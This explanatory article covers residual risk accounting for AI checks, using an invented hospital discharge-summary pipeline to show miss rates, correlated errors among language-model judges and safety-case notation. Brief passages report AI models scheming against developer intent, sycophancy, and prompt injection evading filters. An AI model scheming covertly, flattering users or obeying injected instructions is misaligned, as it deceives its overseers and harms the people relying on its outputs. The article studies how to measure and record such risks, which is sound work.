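# Residual risk accounting in AI systems: recording what a check leaves unchecked and who inherits it

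## Basic terms and a running example

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken steps against a danger. Seat belts make injuries in car crashes rarer and milder, but some belted passengers are still hurt, and the remaining risk of injury is the residual risk. In AI systems, many of these steps are checks. A *check* is any step that verifies an output, an action or a component, such as a test, a fixed rule, a second model that acts as judge, or a human review. Every check leaves some risk, and residual risk accounting is the practice of identifying that risk, judging its size, recording it, assigning it to someone who will answer for it, and keeping the record with the work as it moves on. This practice combines several older ones and is not an established standard.

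Much of the practice comes from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers who write one must also document what they did about the risks they could not design out. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that called for safety cases from the makers of infusion pumps. In computer security, the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws on security manuals that define *residual risk* as whatever risk is left once an organisation's security measures are in place. In US government practice, a senior official has to accept that remaining risk before a system may operate.

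The practice is new in chains of AI agents. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens when a claim is passed down such a chain but the note that nobody verified it is lost. Hu reports that earlier researchers had named this danger and proposed remedies but had not measured its effect on the decision at the end of the chain.

### Agents, layers and handoffs

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes features that agents have in common. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most agents now coming into use run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Developers give the model written instructions, a memory that stores information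 from earlier work, and tools for tasks such as searching a database or writing to a file. They also add controls, such as limits on which records the agent may open and points at which a human must approve an action.

An *agent system* contains one or more agents. In the simplest system with several agents, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In other systems, a supervising agent calls on specialists, or agents work at the same time and pass tasks among themselves. A *layer* is one stage of any such system that receives work, acts on it or checks it, and passes it on. A layer can be an agent, an ordinary program or a person.

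A *handoff* is the passing of work from one layer, agent, person or organisation to the next. Software developers often use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff happens when one agent gives control of a conversation to a specialist agent. If a manager agent instead calls the specialist as a tool, the manager keeps control of the reply. OpenAI advises developers to decide first "who owns the final user-facing answer". That decision settles which agent speaks to the user, but not who is responsible for mistakes in the answer.

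Handoffs matter because an error in one step usually spreads to later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that makes up an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or far too little. Agents can also lose or misread information as they pass it on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Cemri and colleagues that attributed a large share of failures in multi-agent systems to this.

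### The discharge-summary example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses agents to write discharge summaries, the letters it issues when patients go home. Each letter gives the patient's diagnoses, treatment, medicines, allergies and plan for further care.

| Layer | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting agent | The patient's chart | Picks out the facts for the letter |
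| Drafting agent | The extracted facts | Writes a draft summary |
| Checker | The draft and the hospital's prescribing record | Compares the medicines in the two and flags differences |
| Memory step | The notes of the earlier layers, including the checker's | Condenses them into a short note |
| Clinician | The draft and the short note | Reads, corrects and signs |
| Family doctor | The signed letter | Continues the patient's care |

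The hospital produces 1,000 summaries, and 50 of them contain a medicine error when they reach the checker. A medicine error means that a drug or dose in the draft differs from the prescribing record, or that the draft leaves a drug out. The checker catches 80% of the summaries with a medicine error and wrongly flags 4% of those without one. It does not check allergies.

Hospitals already use similar tools, though usually simpler ones. NHS England has introduced one at two London hospital trusts, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026). It drafts the letter from the medical record and is legally classed as a medical device of the lowest risk. Researchers at Imperial College London took 1,294 real hospital stays, gave half of them a summary drafted by a language model, and had 12 doctors rate the summaries without knowing which ones the model had drafted. In an American study of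 384 discharges, physicians used the machine's text in 57% of their final notes, and epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) names missing details as the main remaining concern. British doctors' organisations want more evidence before the NHS tool is used more widely, according to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The error rates in the example do not come from any of these reports and are included to make the later reasoning concrete.

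### What "passed" means

Suppose the checker returns "passed" for one patient's summary. This means that a program compared the medicines in the draft with the prescribing record as it stood at that moment and reported no differences, using a method that misses some real ones. The program did not check the allergies, the diagnosis, or whether the prescribing record itself was correct.

Few people will read the word that way three steps later. A clinician with a dozen letters to sign who sees a note that a draft passed may well take the note to cover the whole letter. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that NIST is now revising, cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings. IMDA raises a related worry that human approvers can come to trust a system's output too readily or grow tired of its alerts. If the clinician skims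 the medicines because the checker has passed them, the first check has weakened the clinician's own review. The two together then catch fewer errors than separate tests of each would lead someone to expect.

A flag, like a pass, is not final. The checker flags some correct summaries, so a flag is a reason to look again, not proof of an error.

The remedy starts with a *verification status*, a label that records whether a claim has been verified, by what means and within what limits. One usable status is "Medicines compared with the prescribing record; allergies not checked". The word "passed" alone omits both the means and the limits.

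### Residual risk and the risk before safeguards

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The risk before safeguards, which risk managers often call inherent risk, is what patients would face if the drafting agent's letters went straight to the family doctor. Residual risk is what remains with the safeguards in place. A safeguard can reduce either the probability or the severity of harm. The checker makes a wrong medicine list less likely to leave the hospital, while a telephone number on the letter for urgent queries might limit the damage when one does.

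Because the example has several layers, it has several residual risks. The clinician inherits the risk left after the checker, and the family doctor and the patient inherit the risk left after the clinician's review. A statement of residual risk is therefore incomplete until it names the safeguards it counts, and a figure for one layer can mislead badly when somebody quotes it for the whole system.

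Feakins and colleagues give an example from AI development. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that a training method cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the rate remaining after this safeguard may count as residual risk that the developer accepts. Both rates include only scheming that the tests could detect. Any scheming that the tests cannot detect would also be part of the residual risk, but its rate is unknown.

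Official definitions of residual risk differ in how clearly they include risks that nobody treated. *Framing Risk*, from NIST, adopts an international definition, "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means whatever an organisation does about a risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), another chapter of the same framework, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The hospital has no automatic check on allergies, so someone who reads the first definition narrowly could leave them out because there was no treatment for any risk to remain after. The second definition plainly includes them. The wider reading is the useful one for accounting, since an untreated danger still reaches the patient.

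### Four things a check can leave behind

*Unexamined cases* are those the check does not cover. The allergies are an example, since running the checker a hundred more times would reveal nothing about them. Failures that arise only when parts of a system work together are harder to spot. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for governing agent systems, lists risks from the interaction of two or more capabilities among the common residual risks. A hospital might test the extracting agent on charts and the drafting agent on complete lists of facts, but never test the drafting agent on a list with a gap in it. NIST asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, which include unexamined cases like these.

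*Missed errors* are errors within the check's scope that it fails to catch. The checker compared the medicines in these letters but still let a wrong list through. A check's *miss rate* is the share of real errors it lets through. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a filter against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read), which may fail on a new attack if its developers trained it only on old ones. A better comparison program would reduce the missed medicine errors, but the allergies need a new check, so the two kinds of leftover should have separate entries.

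*Assumptions* are what the check relies on without testing. The checker treats the prescribing record as correct. If a doctor stopped a drug on the morning ward round and nobody updated the record, the draft and the record will match but both will be wrong, even though the checker worked as designed. Such a letter is not among the 50 with a medicine error, because the example counts only disagreements with the record. Assumptions also change with the setting. NIST observes that an organisation that deploys a model may not recognise that its own use carries risks the developer did not foresee. A checker tested only on adult wards would rely on an untested assumption if used on a children's ward, where doses depend on body weight.

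*Tolerated problems* are those that somebody knows about and has decided to accept. Suppose the checker also notes, outside the error counts above, that a letter gives a drug's brand name where the record has its generic name. The drug is the right one, but a patient who has it at home under both names might take it twice. The hospital decides to send the letters anyway. Feakins and colleagues mention an example from AI development, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Training on human ratings can increase sycophancy, and a developer may choose to accept that increase.

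A gap can change category. The allergy gap is at first an unexamined case. Once the hospital's managers learn of it and keep the checker running unchanged, they have in effect chosen to tolerate it, even if no one wrote the choice down.

### Owner, acceptance, transfer and discharge

A *residual item* is one specific thing that a check left unchecked, uncertain or assumed. Examples are "the checker does not compare allergies" and "nobody has confirmed the penicillin allergy in this patient's letter". A problem remains an item even if someone has decided to tolerate it. A *residual record* is the written entry for an item, attached to the claim or output it concerns.

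Each item needs an *owner*, the named person or organisation that must act on it or answer for it. Feakins and colleagues write that in safety engineering, the risk owner decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. The hospital might make its chief pharmacist the owner of the allergy gap. The patient, who would suffer the allergic reaction, bears the risk without owning it. The checker cannot be the owner either, because a program cannot answer for anything. IMDA also holds that humans remain responsible when agents act on their own.

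*Acceptance* is a decision to live with a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. For example, the hospital's medical director accepts a risk by reading the entry on allergies and deciding that, for three months, letters may go out relying on the clinicians' own reading. A clinician who signs a letter without knowing that the checker skips allergies has not accepted that risk, even if her signature appears to cover it. Dayos, a company whose practice IMDA describes, limits the risk it accepts. It lets an agent handle password resets and similar requests without an engineer because the errors are minor and reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The agent does not handle production deployments or security changes.

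*Transfer* moves an item to a new owner who has been told about it and has agreed to take it. If the hospital asked the family doctor's practice to confirm allergies with each patient, and the practice agreed, the practice would own the item. Until then, the chief pharmacist owns it. Posting the letter does not transfer the item, even with a line of small print at the foot, because the practice has not agreed to take it.

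*Discharge* means closing an item because new evidence has settled it. (It does not refer here to a patient's discharge from hospital.) If a pharmacist phones the patient, goes through the allergies and finds that the letter lists them correctly, the item for that letter closes. The item for the checker stays open because one phone call is no evidence about the next patient's letter. It would stay open even after the medical director's acceptance, because that permits the hospital to carry the risk for three months but does not check the allergies.

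## Finding and sizing what a check has not covered

A check's gaps depend on the claim people use it to support. The hospital's medicine check covers most of "these medicines match the prescribing record" but only a little of "this letter is accurate". A team looking for gaps therefore has to start from the claim, and can then work in five steps.

1. State the claim in one sentence, with the outputs and the setting it covers. The hospital's might be "Discharge summaries from the adult wards that pass the checker are accurate."
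2. List what the check examined. Here that means the drug names and doses in the draft and in the record.
3. List what the check could not see. Besides the allergies and diagnoses, these include the plan for further care and the tablets a patient buys without a prescription.
4. List what the check took on trust. Besides an up-to-date record, the program relied on a draft that belonged to the right patient, and whoever reads the result relies on the program having really run.
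5. Give each item a size, or mark it "not sized". A size is a number together with the measurement behind it.

Sizing comes last because an unchecked item belongs in the record even if no one can estimate its size, and a team that sizes items as it finds them will be tempted to drop those it cannot measure.

The third step is the hardest, since it asks people to list what they have not thought of. One useful prompt comes from Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents that change things outside themselves. They observe that evaluations tend to measure either whether the model chose a plausible action or whether the final state matched a benchmark's test. A safe action depends on a whole chain of conditions, and each one is a place to look for a gap. Suppose the hospital lets an agent send the signed letters:

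| What has to hold | How it could fail at the hospital | What would show that it held |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understood the request | It sends the first draft instead of the corrected letter | A comparison of the sent file with the signed one |
| The person asking had the authority | A temporary doctor without signing rights approves the letter | The hospital's list of staff who may sign |
| The action was permitted at that moment | The patient has withdrawn consent to share the record | A consent check just before sending |
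| The system carried out the action as assumed | The mail system drops the second page | A copy of what the system transmitted |
| Someone observed the final state and any side effects | The letter lands in the file of another patient with the same name | A query to the practice's own records |
| A failure would lead to containment or repair | Nobody can recall a letter after a pharmacist spots a mistake | A rehearsal of a recall |

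Neither the medicine check nor the sending agent's report that it sent the letter supplies any of this evidence. Zhu and Cai point out that a fluent explanation from the agent verifies nothing in the chain. They also note that fixed tests work best on structured data such as database fields and transaction receipts. A goal like "make this document accurate" has no single test, so some of it will always rest on human judgement. The chain is an analysis drawn from a literature review, and its value as a checklist is so far only plausible.

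Checks on individual steps can also miss errors between them. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the son of a navigator who explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent split the question into four steps. It correctly found the birthplace, Guadalajara in Mexico, then looked for a navigator associated with that region and returned the wrong man. The third step was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" returned by the second step, but the second step had returned a person. The agent answered James Cook. Every check on every step passed, because each answer was present, was of the type its own step called for and appeared in a text the agent had retrieved. The system lacked a simple rule comparing what the second step produced with what the third step needed, which would have caught the mistake. For the same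 reason, the hospital needs to ask separately about the letter as a whole, even if the extraction, the drafting and the medicines have each passed their own test.

### The error rate among letters that passed

For errors within the check's scope, the share of passed outputs that are wrong measures the risk the next layer inherits. That share depends on three rates: the base rate, *b*, which is the share of outputs that contain an error before the check; the miss rate, *m*, which is the share of those wrong outputs that the check passes; and the false-alarm rate, *f*, which is the share of correct outputs that the check flags.

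Outputs that pass are of two kinds. Wrong outputs that slip through make up *b* × *m* of the total, and correct outputs that the check leaves alone make up (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*). The share of errors among everything that passed is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

P(error | pass) = (*b* × *m*) / (*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*))

At the hospital, 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a medicine error, and the checker misses 20% of them, so 10 pass. Of the 950 summaries without an error, the checker wrongly flags 4%, or 38, and passes 912. Errors therefore remain in 10 of the 922 passed summaries, or about 1.1%, compared with 5% of summaries before the check. The checker flags the other 78 summaries, but only 40 of them contain an error.

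The share of passed letters that are still wrong (1.1%) is easy to confuse with the share of errors the checker misses (20%). The first figure is much lower mostly because the drafting agent got 95% of the letters right, which left few errors for the checker to miss. Quoting the 1.1% as a measure of the checker's quality therefore makes the checker look better than it is.

The formula also shows which measurements deserve the most effort. If the base rate doubled to 10%, 20 errors would remain among 884 passed letters, or 2.3%. Doubling the miss rate has nearly the same effect, at 2.1%. Raising the false-alarm rate from 4% to 20% increases the figure only to 1.3%, though it would burden staff with 190 false flags. Because the base rate depends on the drafting agent, the error rate among passed letters can double without any change to the checker.

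None of this applies to allergies, which have no check. Every allergy error gets through, so the rate after the check equals the base rate, which nobody at the hospital has measured. The accurate entry is "not sized: no check and no count of allergy errors in drafts". Entering zero would be false, and so would entering 1.1%, which counts only disagreements about medicines. The 1.1% figure also leaves out severity, since a missing vitamin and a tenfold overdose each count as one error.

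To estimate the miss rate, someone who can tell which letters are really wrong has to read letters the checker passed as well as those it flagged. A hospital that only reviews flags will learn its false-alarm rate but never see a miss. When the check is a language model, asking it for a verdict several times and inferring its error rates from its consistency can give estimates that are much too low. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tried a statistical version of this method on agents that check and repair their own plans. In all eight configurations built on Qwen models, the method underestimated the rate of wrongly accepted plans by 16 to 31 percentage points. For one Llama model, it got that rate about right but badly underestimated how often the model rejected good plans. Because the method only measures consistency, a model that makes the same mistake every time appears reliable.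 The method can't be used on a fixed program, because repeating the check gives the same verdict.

### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the hospital estimates the size of the allergy gap. A pharmacist takes 300 letters at random, checks the allergies listed in each one with the patient, and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since a sample of 300 letters could miss a rare error.

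If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* letters in a row without an error is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For a rate of 1% and 300 letters, that chance is about 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher rate. Finding no errors in 300 letters therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. When no errors are found, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of letters, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 letters without an error. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

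The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. The pharmacist's result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about ten allergy errors in a batch of 1,000 letters. The hospital can still replace "not sized" with "below about 1%, from 300 letters".

The upper bound on a checker's miss rate should be calculated from the test cases that contain errors. If the hospital tests a new version of its medicine checker on 300 letters at a base rate of 5%, only about 15 of them will contain an error. Even if the checker misses none of those, the upper bound on its miss rate is 18%, barely better than the old version's 20%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 letters that contain errors, or around 6,000 letters in all, with no misses.

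A correctly calculated bound applies only under the conditions of the test. The cases must be a random sample of the letters the hospital will produce. They must also be reasonably independent, so 300 letters that one ward wrote from one template count as fewer than 300 cases. The reader must be able to recognise a failure, and nobody can have adjusted the system on those letters beforehand.

The system also has to stay the same, which is hard to guarantee when it uses someone else's model. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that behaviour may change with no visible change to the product's code when a supplier releases a new model version or a team updates the documents that the model searches. Zhou proposes a frozen set of tests that the team reruns after every such change. Figures from elsewhere also have limits. A benchmark result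 typically leaves out live permissions and changing interfaces, according to Zhu and Cai, and a company's tests of its own product often lack independent replication and a full count of the attempts.

Changing the model that writes the drafts can be enough to make a measured miss rate inaccurate. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested language models as judges on pairs of answers, one of them deliberately flawed. The original flaws came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For 200 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new flawed answers with the same kinds of error, and an automatic filter rated the two sets as equally subtle. Every judge did worse on the new set, with scores shifting by 17.8 points on average and by as much as 40. The ranking of the judges stayed nearly the same, so the first test was still a fair guide to which judge was best, but not to how many errors it would miss.

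Better drafting models may make this worse. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers and found that stronger writers' errors were harder to detect. A strong model tends to carry an early mistake through consistently, so the result looks coherent. Suppose the hospital upgrades its drafting agent and the base rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the remaining errors are subtler and the miss rate rises from 20% to 40%. Then 12 errors pass instead of 10, and the error rate among passed letters rises to about 1.3%. A real upgrade may not behave like this, and the hospital can only find out by measuring both rates again.

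### Several checks in a row

The clinician reviews after the checker. If she catches half of the 10 remaining errors, 5 are left. Multiplying 50 errors by the checker's 20% miss rate and the clinician's 50% miss rate also gives 5, but this calculation is valid only if her misses are independent of the checker's, meaning that an error the checker missed is no harder for her to catch than any other.

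Often the errors will be harder to catch. A confusing drug name can mislead both a program and a tired reader, even if the word "passed" gives her no false comfort. If the errors that get past the checker also tend to get past her, she might catch only 1 of the 10, leaving 9.

Separate tests cannot tell these two cases apart. Suppose the hospital tests the clinician on all 50 letters with errors, without showing her the checker's results, and she catches 25:

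| | Of the 40 errors the checker catches | Of the 10 errors the checker misses | Her total | Errors left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | She catches 20 | She catches 5 | 25 of 50 | 5 |
| Shared misses | She catches 24 | She catches 1 | 25 of 50 | 9 |

Her catch rate is 50% in both rows. Among the 922 letters that passed the checker, the error rate after her review is about 0.5% in the first row and 1.0% in the second, where she hardly improves on the checker's work. The hospital needs to know her miss rate on the errors that the checker missed. It can measure this by collecting letters with such errors and counting how many she corrects, but this takes time because only 10 turn up in every 1,000. Planting errors is quicker, but they have to resemble the ones the drafting agent makes.

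Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens over a longer series. The model gives each error its own probability of getting past a check. Easy errors drop out early, so the errors that reach the fourth or fifth check are mostly those that get past this kind of check nearly every time. The error rate after *k* checks follows the same formula as before, with the miss rate replaced by the share of errors that survive all *k*. Under independence that share is the miss rate multiplied by itself *k* times, and with correlated misses it shrinks far more slowly. In Han's worked case, half of the answers are wrong at the start, each check misses 30% of errors on average, no check rejects a correct answer, and any two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.3 (on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical):

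| Checks passed | Wrong answers if misses are independent | Wrong answers if misses correlate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Someone who assumed independence would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. Testing a single check would not reveal this, because the two columns match in the first row.

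Some errors may pass every check of a certain kind, so repeating those checks will not remove them. If the hospital's program cannot read doses written out in words, and 4 of the 50 errors involve such doses, then at least those 4 will remain even after ten runs. Extra checks can also do harm, because each one rejects some correct answers. Han shows that if errors that nearly always pass are more common than correct answers that nearly always pass, a long enough series of checks rejects correct answers faster than errors.

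These results come from mathematics and simulation, and they reduce everything that checks have in common to one number. They still support sound practical advice, which is to add a check that uses different evidence before adding another of the same kind. For example, a pharmacist who phoned the patient would not share the program's difficulty with written-out doses.

### When one language model judges another

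In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how strongly the misses correlate for language models, which developers now commonly use both to write answers and to judge them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This matters when one model judges another, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider,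 and underrated stronger ones. They recommend measuring the error for each pair of model and judge against known answers.

The extreme case is a model that judges its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh session whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. A checker with that miss rate would pass 35 or 36 of the hospital's 50 errors. To test whether the models were simply lenient in general, the researchers also had each one judge wrong answers from all six without naming the source. Each model's odds of accepting its own errors were between 2.3 and 8.5 times its odds of accepting comparable errors by the others.

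Two remedies did little. When the model solved the problem again without seeing the first answer, it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. Giving the model the verdict so that it could correct itself mostly confirmed the mistake. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the judge's approval. A narrower check helped more. The model names one visible detail that would distinguish the answer from a rival, a fresh session records that detail without seeing either answer, and the recorded detail decides the verdict. This lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hides the first answer from the judge. The six models were small and the task was visual, so 71.0% is a poor guide to what a leading model would miss in a text.

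Leading models make fewer mistakes as judges, but their remaining mistakes overlap heavily. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

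A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ). Three judges with an average correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. This number describes how much independent information the votes contain, but Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

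In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Recording only that "nine models agreed" would have hidden an error rate of about 9%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

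Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a leading model and a smaller open model had an error correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models from different companies, at 91.5% against 93.3%, because the small models are weaker. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper, faster type of judge erred in largely the same places, so running one after the other gained little. The researchers could not say whether the cause was shared training, literal reading of the instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

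These studies rule out multiplying the miss rates of two language models without first measuring how often both models miss the same errors. None of the studies supplies a miss rate that the hospital could copy into its own records.

### Fixed checks and the VReAct pilot

A check written as ordinary program logic does not share a model's systematic errors, and it takes almost no compute to run. Afoud and Wu tried to find out how much such checks contribute compared with model judges. Their proposal, VReAct, uses the software engineering idea that each level of a specification should have its own test. Fixed rules, which they call gates, first check each result for basic requirements, such as whether an answer exists and has the right type. A language model then judges only the results that pass, and the system declines to answer if it runs out of attempts.

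The pilot used only five questions, each needing four linked facts, and one small model with 8 billion parameters in every role. The researchers ran five versions of the system, 47 times in total. The two versions without checks never produced an answer in 20 runs. Half of those runs hit a step limit, and the other half, with the limit removed, continued until the model's provider cut them off. A version with gates and no separate planning stage answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Adding a planning stage to it cut the correct answers to one in ten.

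Across all the runs, Afoud and Wu counted nine corrections, eight of which came from gates. Gates led to more corrections because they rejected work 24 times and model judges only 3 times; in each group, a third of the rejections led to a correction. The gates also had more chances to reject work, since they ran in three versions of the system, while the judges ran in one and received only work the gates had already passed. Afoud and Wu counted a correction when the system produced a different answer and then accepted it, which does not show that the new answer was right.

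The pilot has further limits, most of which the researchers state. The versions with gates also had loop controls, such as a rule against repeating the same action, and that rule alone might explain why they stopped running endlessly. The second pass through the questions repeated the first exactly, so the ten runs provide only five independent results. No version gave a confidently wrong answer, the kind of error that matters most to whoever receives the work, so the pilot could not test whether gates catch such answers. They did appear in informal trials with larger models, and the model judge rejected some that every gate had passed.

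The pilot does support turning errors that a model judge catches repeatedly into gates, and keeping the judge for questions of meaning that no rule can express. The judge's one correction was to an answer that consisted of an unfilled placeholder. All seven answer gates had passed it, and a new gate to catch it took three lines of code. A gate always returns the same result for the same answer, but it still passes any error its rule does not describe.

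### Gaps that tests of regulated software leave

A team can learn about some gaps from published work. Zhou describes how to test language-model features in regulated products such as clinical research software, and lists several risks that remain after the tests. People keep inventing new attacks, so a set of known attacks goes out of date. Tests for bias compare selected groups and can miss unfairness in settings or combinations that nobody tried. Methods for detecting made-up statements often compare an answer with source documents, and can fail when those documents are ambiguous, incomplete or biased. A company that rents its model from a supplier may lack the logs and controls that the tests require.

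Zhou's framework combines published research with experience from one product, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations. The list is therefore a good starting point for the third step of the procedure, but it does not show how large any of these gaps is. For high-consequence decisions, Zhou recommends that a person verify the model's output. That person is another check in the series, with their own miss rate, and may well miss some of the same errors as the earlier checks.

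Most of these items will start as "not sized", and some can be sized later. The hospital could estimate differences between groups by having a pharmacist review equal numbers of letters for older and younger patients. Attacks are harder to size. If a security team tries 300 ways of planting false instructions in a patient's chart and none succeeds, the hospital cannot apply the 1% bound, because the next attacker will not pick a method at random from the team's list. The hospital can record the 300 attempts, the methods used and the date, but it should leave the size of the remaining risk blank.

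## How safety cases state what remains in doubt

A safety case ties each doubt to the claim it weakens. A list of gaps lacks that link, so it does not show how much each gap matters. Safety engineers have several ways to mark these doubts and decide which to tolerate, but they disagree about whether to put numbers on them. AI developers have recently begun to borrow these methods.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

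A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "letters that pass the checker are accurate". *Evidence* is an observation, such as a test result. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. Together they form a tree with one claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s and the practice of organising it around claims to the 1990s. The paper uses the wider term "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security.

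Doubts are often found in the steps between claims. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a team that claims its testing is sound because it can tell right results from wrong ones, follows a proper procedure, and tests the same software that people will use. All of that could be true while the testing is still unsound, for instance because the tests include only easy cases. The team therefore also needs to claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests, and to give evidence for that claim. Adding this claim makes the step *deductive*, meaning that the conclusion follows from the parts. Otherwise the step is *inductive*, and the parts only make the conclusion more likely.

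Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a safety case's argument to be deductive eventually. Until then, they suggest adding to each incomplete step a claim that amounts to "something is missing here", with no supporting evidence. This lets the team keep working and readers see which steps are unfinished.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing these trees. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s, and a group of users from industry and universities published a standard in 2011. GSN calls a claim a *goal* and draws it as a rectangle. A *strategy* explains how the team breaks a goal into smaller ones, and a *solution* points to evidence. Other symbols show where the argument is limited or unfinished:

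- *Context* gives the setting or the definitions that a goal depends on. The argument offers no support for the goal in any other setting.
- An *assumption* is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it.
- An *undeveloped goal*, marked with a hollow diamond, is a claim that the team has stated but not yet supported.

Here is a small argument for the hospital's checker, written in words. The counts in the running example serve as the results of a test in which a pharmacist read all 1,000 letters.

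- Goal 1: Letters from the adult wards that pass the checker are accurate enough to go to a clinician for signature.
  - Context: The adult wards, the present drafting agent, and a limit of 2% on letters with a medicine error. *Open: nobody has set limits for the other parts of the letter.*
  - Strategy: Argue separately about the medicines, the allergies, the diagnoses and the plan for further care.
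  - Assumption: No other part of the letter can harm a patient. *Open: untested.*
  - Goal 2: At most 2% of these letters list medicines that differ from the prescribing record.
    - Solution: The test, in which 10 of the 922 letters that passed had a medicine error.
  - Goal 3: The letters list the patient's allergies correctly. *Open: undeveloped.*
  - Goal 4: The diagnoses and the plan for further care are correct. *Open: undeveloped.*
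  - Assumption: The prescribing record is up to date. *Open: untested.*

Ten errors in 922 letters give a 95% upper bound of about 1.8%, so the test supports Goal 2. It does not support Goal 1, because two of the three goals beneath it have no evidence. The assumption about the prescribing record belongs under Goal 1 because Goal 2 covers only agreement with the record and would be true even if the record were out of date.

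The symbols in a safety case diagram do not show how serious an open point is or who has to deal with it. A neat diagram can also reassure people too easily. The official review of the Royal Air Force's 2006 Nimrod crash gave a similar warning about arguments that start from the conclusion they are meant to test.

### Contracts between separately written arguments

The hospital did not build the extracting agent, so it may not be able to write the part of the argument about that agent. GSN lets different teams write separate *modules*, each with its own goals and evidence. When one module relies on another to support a goal, a *contract* can record the goal the first requires, the goal the second supports, and whether their contexts and assumptions are compatible.

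Suppose the hospital needs the extracting agent to copy every allergy in the chart. The supplier's argument supports a weaker goal, that the agent copies at least 99% of the allergies in typed charts. A contract that sets the two goals side by side shows two residual items. The agent may miss up to 1% of allergies in typed charts, and nobody has evidence about handwritten charts. If the hospital wrote only "see supplier's safety case" under its own goal, it would record neither item.

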